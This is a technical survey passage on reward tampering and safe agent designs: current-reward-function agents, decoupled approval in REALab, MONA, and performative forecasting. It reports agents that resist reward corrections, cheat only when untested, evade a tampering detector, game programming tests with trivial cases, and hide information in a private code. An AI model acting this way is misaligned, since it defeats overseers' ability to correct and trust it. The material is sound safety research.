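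Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem. He was designing "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any part of their own source code, including the part that defines their reward. His solution was to have the agent judge every imagined future with its current reward function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) quotes him as saying that a Gödel machine rewrites its utility function only after proving the rewrite useful "according to the present utility function". Daniel Dewey discussed a similar method in 2011, and Everitt and colleagues later formalised the idea as current-reward-function optimization.

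Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, and Θ_t the reward function in force at that step. An agent that plans at step k can choose between two sums to maximise:

standard: E[Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)]
current reward function: E[Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)].

Both sums run over the steps after k and differ in one subscript. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that discovers a command for replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the program discounts the future by 1% a step, receiving 1 at every step forever is worth 100, and no way of playing chess can be worth more. A standard agent therefore issues the command. An agent that scores the same future with its current utility function gives the command a low score, because it would stop trying to win after issuing it.

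To use the method, an agent needs a model that predicts states, so that it can apply the reward function to them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this is easiest when the agent knows its reward function. Many learners see only the numbers the function produces.

### Two places for a stop-gradient

An agent that always plans with its current reward function may undo its own work. It might spend an hour pushing rocks into a goal area, receive a new reward function that favours diamonds, and spend the next hour clearing the rocks out. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, and a designer has to decide whether the agent should account for that inconsistency when planning.

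The decision is easiest to see in a case with two actions. The first action, a₁, affects the reward function Θ₂ that the agent will have next. The agent then picks a₂ to suit Θ₂, and both actions determine the final state S. The chain rule splits the slope of the reward R(S; Θ₂) with respect to a₁ into three parts:

through the world: R_S · ∂S/∂a₁
through the later choice: R_S · ∂S/∂a₂ · da₂/dΘ₂ · dΘ₂/da₁
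through the scoring: R_Θ · dΘ₂/da₁.

Here R_S and R_Θ are the derivatives of the reward with respect to the state and the reward function. A standard agent counts all three parts. Scoring the plan with the current reward function removes the scoring part, as a stop-gradient on Θ₂ would. Unlike a stop-gradient, it also replaces the value of Θ₂ with that of Θ₁. The part that runs through the agent's later choice remains, because a new reward function would still change that choice.

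Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering (TI stands for time-inconsistency) if it takes into account how its later self will act. That later self will pursue whatever reward function it has then, so the agent has an incentive to preserve its current one. Steve Omohundro made the same argument in 2008 for why capable agents will protect their goals. A TI-ignoring agent has a second stop-gradient, on its prediction of its own later actions. It plans as if it will keep pursuing its current reward function even if that function is changed, so it has no reason to change or protect it.

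The TI-ignoring agent is also simpler to program because its planner only has to predict states. A TI-considering planner has to work backwards from the last step, calculating what the agent would do under every reward function it might have by then.

In 2016, Everitt, Filan and colleagues preferred the TI-considering design, which they called realistic. They proved that every optimal policy of such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself. The TI-ignoring agent, which they called ignorant, might wreck its own circuitry because it places no value on keeping it intact. But they conceded that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistaken utility function, and might even turn itself into an agent that no longer learns or explores. The later paper leaves the choice open, since it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than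 letting the user change it.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in a small gridworld, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles hold the function's parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and stepping on either switches that reward between −1 and +1.

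A simplified version with one rock and one diamond shows how each agent decides. Suppose that an item delivered by the direct route, which passes the user, earns its reward for ten steps. Walking round the user costs one of those steps, and visiting the parameter tiles costs three. The agents then score their plans as follows:

| Plan | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
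| Pass the user | 10 | −10 | **10** |
| Walk round the user | 9 | **9** | 9 |
| Visit the parameter tiles first | **14** | 0 | 7 |

The standard agent changes the diamond parameter to +1, so that delivering either item gives positive reward, and delivers both. The TI-considering agent predicts that if it passed the user, it would then deliver the diamond, which is worth −1 per step under its current reward function, so it avoids the user and delivers the rock. The TI-ignoring agent takes the direct route, planning to deliver the rock. The user corrects its reward function on the way, and the agent replans and delivers the diamond.

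Everitt and colleagues derive the same results for the full gridworld. The TI-ignoring agent does what the user wants, but partly because of where the user is standing. If passing the user took one step more than avoiding him, the agent would avoid him and deliver the rock. If a parameter tile lay on the shortest route, the agent would walk over it and change its reward function by accident. In the terms of the previous section, the reward function has to be stable as well as delicate.

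### What the designs assume

The argument that a TI-considering agent will only ever protect its reward function depends on three assumptions:

- **The reward function is private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people or programs can read the function, since the agent may then gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- **The reward function is uninformative** about how the world works. This fails if a user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, because the agent might then alter the function just to see what the user does.
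- **The reward function is concerned only with states**, and not with what the reward function itself will be. This fails if a designer tries to discourage tampering by adding a penalty for any change to the function. The penalty gives the agent a reason to block the user's corrections too.

A TI-ignoring agent needs only the first and last of these. It plans without considering what its later selves might learn from a new reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function to get information.

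Even when all three assumptions hold, an agent can leave its reward function alone and give it false inputs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. A car that has tricked its GPS receiver still needs an accurate estimate of its location in order to plan, and it would earn no reward because that estimate would show it hasn't arrived. The method works only if the designer can write a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

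### Learning a reward function without influencing it

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but never prepares for them. Even when it is uncertain what the user wants, it has no reason to find out. Everitt and colleagues describe two alternatives in which the agent plans for what it will learn but cannot gain by steering what it learns. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues call such learning processes uninfluenceable.

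In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the rock or the diamond, as far as the agent knows, and that delivering the right item earns +1 per step for ten steps, while the wrong one earns −1 per step. Delivering either item immediately has an expected reward of 0. Asking the user first takes one step and leaves nine steps at +1, for a total of 9, so a direct learner asks. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a general result of this kind, that under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility.

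Direct learning is easy to program wrongly. A natural shortcut is to estimate the intended reward function from the feedback received so far and score all plans with that estimate, but this accidentally produces a TI-ignoring agent. In the example, the estimate averages +1 and −1 to give either item a reward of 0, so the agent gains nothing by asking.

The other alternative is a counterfactual reward function. The designer chooses a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent works out what reward function the user would have given it under that policy, and maximises that function in the real world. In the gridworld, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds.

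With either method, the agent still has an incentive to seek information. This is usually welcome, but it means the agent has reason to force an answer out of an unwilling user as well as to ask a willing one. Both kinds of agent may also ignore a real correction. A direct learner does so if its model of the user implies that the correction is uninformative. The designer has to supply this model, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn how feedback relates to it. A counterfactual agent ignores a correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

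Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would plan for what it expects to learn but ignore the possibility that someone might change the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Standard algorithms that ignore interference

Some common algorithms already ignore certain changes without any special design. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what agents learn when the action carried out can differ from the one they chose, for example because a supervisor steps in. The answer depends on a detail of the update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s, and both build the estimate from the reward just received plus the Q-value of a next action.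 They differ in which next action they use:

Q-learning uses the action with the highest Q-value, Virtual Sarsa uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually carried out.

The first two never use the supervisor's substitute as the next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that, with enough exploration, both learn the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. Empirical Sarsa's updates reflect interference at later steps but not at the present one. Evolution strategies vary a whole policy and keep the changes that raise total reward, so they respond to every effect on reward, including effects through the parameter channel that policy gradients leave out.

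In one experiment, each agent chooses between doing a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and gives the agent a reward of −3. The environment overrides the agent's choice of place 10% of the time. The average rewards below follow from these payoffs, and the last two columns come from two other gridworlds.

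| Algorithm | Place chosen | Exploits in simulation? | Exploits in reality? | Average reward | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Yes | Tries to, and is stopped | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Yes | Tries to, and is stopped | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | No | Yes | 2.7 | Yes | No |

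In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well when tested and cheat afterwards. An honest agent would have averaged 1.8. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents with the lowest reward, because those agents cheat openly and so reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

The whisky example shows how ignoring interference can hurt an agent's performance. Drinking the whisky gives a small reward but makes most later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drink it because they plan as if their later choices will be carried out. A designer can avoid this by recording the action the agent chose, instead of the one it carried out, whenever the agent should learn from the difference. The agent then treats drunkenness as part of the world and learns to avoid it, while still ignoring the off switch in its planning.

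Everitt and colleagues infer from these results that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa TI-considering. The inference is plausible, but Langlois and Everitt tested changes to actions, which differ from changes to the reward function. Q-learning trains on whatever reward it receives, so it still learns to tamper if the tampered function gives more reward.

### A test with deep reinforcement learning

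Most work on current-reward-function optimization consists of theory and small examples. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a version for standard deep-learning agents. Their agent first learns to predict rewards from data without cheating. Later, when it receives a reward that differs from its prediction, it makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies using its current reward estimates, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

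In one version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the reward for each rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary agent learns to use the switch and collect rocks. The modified agent predicts that learning from the +10 would make it collect rocks, which it rates poorly by its current estimates, so it discards the experience. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

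Replacing the suspicious rewards with large penalties worked less well than discarding them. The penalties also discouraged the copies from cheating, which made it harder to tell what the new experience would have taught them. A simpler agent, trained on a frozen copy of the initial reward predictor, did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the predictor had errors, and in one run its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed.

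The agent is TI-considering because it predicts how its behaviour would change and judges that change by its current values, so it shares the weakness of the agent that walked round the user. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. The method gave no protection without initial training on clean data. It also failed in a gridworld where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, until the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

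### When the reward function is a person

The reward function of a recommender or chatbot may represent a user's preferences, in which case the agent's current reward function is whatever the user wants today. Carroll and colleagues study this case and describe one of their designs as essentially identical to the TI-ignoring agent. That design is therefore prone to reward lock-in, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

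Another example shows that ignoring a change in the user can make an agent behave worse. Clickbait earns high reward at first but leaves users disillusioned, so they value everything on the site less. An ordinary agent that plans at least two steps ahead counts this loss and recommends news. The TI-ignoring agent evaluates the future using the preferences of a user who still trusts the site, so it doesn't count the loss and recommends clickbait.

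Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that always serves his initial preferences makes him become a poet and remain one, however miserable he is. The TI-ignoring agent stops encouraging him once he is unhappy, but by then it has already persuaded him to become a poet. His preferences changed because he got what he had asked for, even though the agent had no incentive to change them.

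A reward function can also become corrupted before any agent plans with it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines training from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and a reward model learns from their choices. If the model's better answers also tend to promote a particular brand, people who pick the better answer teach the reward model to favour the brand. This can happen even if the language model is unaware that it is being trained. Judging plans by the current reward function gives no protection against this bias, because the current function already contains it.

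## Rewarding approval that the action taken cannot corrupt

An agent can judge its plans by its current reward function only if it has one. A personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings has only the ratings, and may discover that it can raise them by making the user easier to satisfy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* to ask how an agent can learn from feedback when it can influence every source of it.

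Their method, decoupled approval, separates the action the agent takes from the action it learns about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and the learning rule uses only the supervisor's answer. If the action it carries out tampers with the feedback, this inflates the supervisor's answer, but that answer is no more likely to be about tampering than any other.

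The supervisor answers with a number for approval, which is how much they want the agent to take that action in that situation, given all the later consequences. Because the supervisor has already counted those consequences, the learning rule can be myopic, maximising approval for each step separately and passing no credit back from later steps.

With decoupled approval, the supervisor can answer after the agent has acted. A more obvious safeguard would be for the agent to describe each action and wait for a score before carrying it out. The score would be trustworthy because the agent would not yet have taken the action, but a person would have to respond at every step.

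### The algorithm and the proof

Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of action k in situation s. The policy-gradient version of the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw an action a and a query k independently from the policy π_θ in situation s.
2. Take the action a, which leads to a new situation s′.
3. Ask about k and observe the answer d, which may be corrupted.
4. Change θ by α · d · ∇log π_θ(k | s), where α is the step size.

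If the agent always asked about the action it took, so that k = a, this would be the ordinary score-function estimator.

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds some amount c(s′) to the answer, which depends on the new situation but not on the question. The expected update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)]
= E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The corruption term splits into a product because c(s′) depends on a, and the agent draws a and k independently. The last factor is zero because, summed over actions, Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is the gradient of the total probability, a constant 1. The corruption therefore drops out of the expected update, however large it is. When k = a, the corruption and the gradient depend on the same action, so the term doesn't split and the corruption stays in the update.

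### Working or tampering

Suppose the agent can work, which earns an approval of 1, or tamper, which earns 0 but adds 10 to whatever answer the supervisor gives at that step. There are four combinations of action and question:

| Action taken | Question about | Answer observed |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Working | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tamper | Working | 11 |
| Tamper | Tampering | 10 |

A standard learner asks only about what it did, so it compares 1 for working with 10 for tampering and prefers tampering by 9. A decoupled learner sees all four combinations. If it tampers with probability q, the average answers are

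about working: 1 + 10q
about tampering: 10q.

Working scores 1 more than tampering at every q, so the learner tampers less over time and its average observed feedback, 1 + 9q, falls. Tampering still raises that average, but only through q, a parameter channel that the score-function estimator leaves out, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

The result also holds for some corruptions that are not additive. If tampering replaced every answer with a 10, the average answer would be 1 + 9q about working and 10q about tampering, so working would still score higher by 1 − q. The learner would still move toward working, but more slowly the more often it tampered. At q = 1, every answer would be 10 and the learner would learn nothing.

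### The REALab experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D world that stores feedback in physical objects. Two blocks form a register, and the distance between them represents a number. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading in the episode.

In the main task, the agent controls an avatar with a first-person view and collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple is worth 10 but is behind a door that opens only when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10, and they measured the return in apples actually collected.

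| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

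The agent trained directly on true rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidental knocks. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered equally often.

The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering. It reduced the reward in proportion to its estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode when that probability passed one half. It caught every episode in which a standard agent that had not trained against it tampered. The agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. The detector reduced tampering from 6% to 2% for the agent trained on true rewards, which had no incentive to tamper.

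Most of the improvement over standard RL came from myopic approval, not decoupling. The policy-gradient agent that learned from approval of its own actions tampered in 18% of episodes. It threw a block when it came across one on its way to the apples, but it did not go looking for blocks. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate to 6%. These results are averages over only two training runs, but the drop is larger than the difference in tampering rates between runs, which was less than 3% for all but the standard agents. The small difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is within the variation between runs.

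The experiment gave the approval-based agents a great advantage. Their approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, so it was accurate and available at each of roughly 100 million steps. The experiment therefore tests whether a learner can resist corruption of good approval, but not whether people can supply good approval. The approving network had no information about tampering and never penalised it. This makes the result more impressive, because a real supervisor may not recognise tampering either.

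A second task, of collecting some objects and avoiding others, showed no benefit from decoupling. The approving network had learned to discourage tampering, and all the approval-based agents, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes. Decoupling made a much larger difference in 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten situations and four actions each. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

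Additive corruption also does less harm to learning from approval than to learning from other kinds of feedback. Bumping a register early in an episode often shifted every later reading by the same amount. This shift does not affect an approval learner because it only compares answers. Uesato and colleagues also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator whose actions the register stored as numbers. A shifted number meant a different action, and returns fell to about half for one imitation method and a quarter for another.

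### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Drawing the action and the query independently is not enough to make Q-learning safe, because its running estimate of the approval for each action mixes answers from different stages of training. The policy determines both what the agent does and what it asks about, and the policy changes between those stages.

In the example above, suppose that the agent spends half its time in a phase where it tampers with probability 0.9 and half in a phase where it tampers with probability 0.1:

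| Phase | Average answer about working | Average answer about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers 90% of the time | 10 | 9 |
| Tampers 10% of the time | 2 | 1 |

Working scores 1 higher than tampering in both phases. But the agent asks about tampering mostly in the first phase, when all answers are high, and about working mostly in the second, when all answers are low. If it pools the answers, tampering averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, and working averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The policy is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlated even though neither affects the other.

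The correction divides each update by the probability of asking that question, so rare questions count for more. The pooled averages then become 6 for working and 5 for tampering, which restores the true difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that with this correction, the differences between the learned values converge to the differences in true approval.

They ran each algorithm 100 times on this two-action problem from random starting values. In 98 runs, working was the corrected version's preferred action on more than 80% of steps. The same was true in 15 runs of the uncorrected version and in no runs of ordinary approval Q-learning. The corrected and uncorrected versions receive the same feedback and differ only in the size of their updates, so a designer cannot predict what an algorithm will learn just by knowing its feedback.

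### Where decoupled approval fails

The proof requires corruption to raise all answers equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions are self-aggrandizing, meaning they raise feedback specifically about themselves. For example, an assistant that flatters its user may put the user in a mood to approve of flattery.

Suppose that tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. The average answer about working is then 1, and the average answer about tampering is 10q, where q is the fraction of the time the agent tampers. A decoupled agent learns to stop tampering if it starts below 10%, and learns to tamper always if it starts above 10%. This is still better than standard learning, which prefers tampering by 9 however often the agent tampers at first. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee may hold as long as self-aggrandizing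 actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. Rarity would not help if the effect were permanent. If flattering the user once gave them a lasting taste for flattery, every later answer about it would be inflated, and the agent would learn to flatter.

Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because they have to imagine the result of an action the agent didn't take, whereas they could look at the immediate result of one it did. For a robot, this would be almost impossible with individual motor commands and much easier with actions such as "go to the kitchen". Uesato and colleagues therefore expect people to use approval with high-level actions. But a single high-level action can contain a whole sequence of tampering, so an agent with such actions needs decoupling more.

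The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle, since no person can answer 100 million questions. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval-based systems that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those systems received feedback on actions they took, so it is unclear how much feedback people would need to give about actions they never see.

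### Approval without credit from later steps

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, uses the same myopic learning rule but does not draw a second action. The overseer's foresighted approval applies to the action the agent actually takes. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, an ordinary agent and a MONA agent choose their action at step i as follows:

ordinary: maximise r(s_i, a_i) + the expected sum of later rewards
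MONA: maximise r(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r is the reward for the step and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. To implement this with policy gradients, the program cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on each step as if it were a complete episode. The update for an action therefore doesn't depend on the reward or approval received at later steps.

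The two methods protect against different kinds of tampering. Decoupled approval stops an agent from gaining by an action that immediately corrupts the feedback. MONA doesn't prevent this, but it stops the agent from gaining by an action that sets up later corruption. Farquhar and colleagues call the second kind multi-step reward hacking, and define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but none sufficient on its own.

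They demonstrated such a strategy in a two-step programming task. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code earned reward for each test it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The agents trained with ordinary RL and with MONA received the same rewards, but only ordinary RL used the reward for passing the tests to reinforce how the model had written them.

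After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When the task was to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program then returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on thorough tests that neither had seen.

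Gemini could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this artificial starting point affected what the model explored and learned.

In the loan experiment described earlier, an agent earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one. Judging by cash flow alone was right 70% of the time, so it would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs of each method, the MONA agent settled at roughly 0.4, and the ordinary agent, which hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, exceeded it. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both, on a scale from 0 to 1.

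Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the ordinary agent had developed a strategy that needed both steps. They gave its summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared the copy's decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the copy decided nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was exploiting the way any reader would react to a gloomy summary. Later, the agent understood its own summaries much better than the copy did, which suggests that it had developed a private code. The measure is imperfect, however. The MONA agent wrote neutral summaries but had a similar advantage over the copy, because it had learned to make better decisions in the second step.

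### Longer horizons

Language models were too expensive to train on long tasks, so the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going into the hole, so an honest agent can push in only one. A cheating agent blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole.

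The researchers computed the approval from a policy that does the task honestly. They then varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent optimises, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50 (ordinary RL). With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task honestly and agents with longer horizons increasingly blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. When blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons were safe, but a designer would rarely know in advance how many steps the easiest hack takes.

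The researchers also tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering how to cheat. They ran MONA training three times from a policy that always blocked the camera. In all three runs, the agent unlearned the cheating and learned the honest behaviour in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. This is good evidence that the change in incentives matters by itself, at least in an environment this small.

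In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried ways to collude, including one where an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 signalled how much the bidder could afford, but they always went back to competing, as the MONA agents did. Since ordinary RL never settled on collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it. The researchers suspect a problem with their training setup.

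### The cost of relying on foresight

A MONA agent accounts for long-term consequences only to the extent that its approval reflects them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals each action's true long-term value under that policy. If the approval instead equals the long-term value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert and may do better, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert. An ordinary agent would usually earn more reward than either because it optimises the whole sum of rewards directly, but some of the extra reward may come from hacking.

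The overseer could improve its foresight by consulting a better-informed source, such as a prediction market on how well the agent will do. Farquhar and colleagues explain how this could go wrong in the loan task. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. The researchers recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without observing what the agent does next. It is safer for the overseer to approve only actions that would help it finish the task itself, but this rules out any plan it couldn't carry out. Because all the long-range planning comes through approval, the agent also inherits the overseer's way of reasoning about consequences, including its decision theory.

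An agent trained only on approval might also learn to look useful instead of being useful. This may do little harm if the agent is weak, since an overseer who approves a wrong click can see the result at the next step and approve the click that reverses it. The danger grows with the agent's ability to persuade and with the size of each step. The designer therefore has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may severely constrain a very capable agent.

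A short horizon also doesn't guarantee safety. The first half of a hack may look good for other reasons, and the agent can then exploit the resulting situation. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example where a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, which shows that a longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. They found it hard to prove in general which hacks a given horizon excludes. Their theorem about incentives concerns what training rewards, but a trained model may have tendencies that its training never rewarded.

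### Later evidence on MONA

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* checked the published result and then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the original analysis but are not an independent replication, because they come from the original training runs.

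The learned approval score was the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one trained to predict honest success and the other to predict cheating. The best agent trained on this score never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence for safety because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. Longer training could make the agent more competent or teach it to cheat. The result does show that good performance with perfect approval is little evidence of how an agent would perform with approval that a designer could actually obtain.

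The early-2025 advice against using MONA assumed that people could still catch and patch reward hacks. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern agents often cheat, sometimes against explicit instructions, and reason openly about how to fool the grader. This strengthens the case for training methods that don't depend on catching every hack. But one of the most common hacks the report lists is hard-coding the answers to an existing test, which an agent can do in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues identified the same loophole in their own programming task, where MONA removes the reward for writing easy tests but not the reward for writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

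## Forecasting systems trained to ignore their own influence

A system that only makes forecasts can still influence events, because people act on forecasts. A forecast of a bank run can start one, and a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers elsewhere and leave the road clear. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative and gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes the default more likely. A forecaster whose score depends on how events turn out may learn to use its forecasts to steer them. This is a concern for oracles, the forecast-only systems that AI safety researchers have long proposed as a safer kind of AI.

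### How a score can reward a false forecast

Designers usually train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports its true estimate. One such rule is squared error. If the forecast is p, the loss is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. When the event's chance is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

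The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest at q = 1/2. If the forecaster cannot affect q, it can reduce only the first term, which it does by reporting q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster cannot affect q, and that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

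Now suppose that a forecast of a fuel shortage sends some drivers to fill up early, so that the chance of a shortage is q = 0.2 + 0.4p. Only one forecast is still accurate after drivers have reacted to it. This is the fixed point, where p = 0.2 + 0.4p, so p = 1/3. But a system that counts its influence on drivers has an expected loss of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.2p²,

which is lowest at p = 0. The two forecasts compare as follows:

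| Forecast | Actual chance of a shortage | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.200 |

The best-scoring forecast assigns zero probability to a shortage when the true chance is one in five. This error adds 0.04 to the scoring penalty, but the forecast also calms drivers, which makes the outcome more predictable and reduces the penalty by 0.062.

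A stop-gradient on q removes the reward for calming drivers. The full slope of the expected loss is 0.4p, which is the sum of two parts:

through the forecast itself: 1.2p − 0.4
through the drivers: 0.4 − 0.8p.

With the second part gone, the slope is zero at p = 1/3, and the learner settles on the accurate forecast.

### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that the problem extends beyond squared error. For every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the true estimate gets the best score, they construct cases that have a single fixed point and a different forecast that scores better. They also prove that if the public's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. This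 second result excludes forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the error is at most the sensitivity of the event to the forecast times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the fuel example this limit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the error of the best-scoring forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, large enough to mislead someone who relies on the forecast.

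For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the incentive to be accurate then varies enormously with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for yes-or-no questions.

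### Treating the outcome as given

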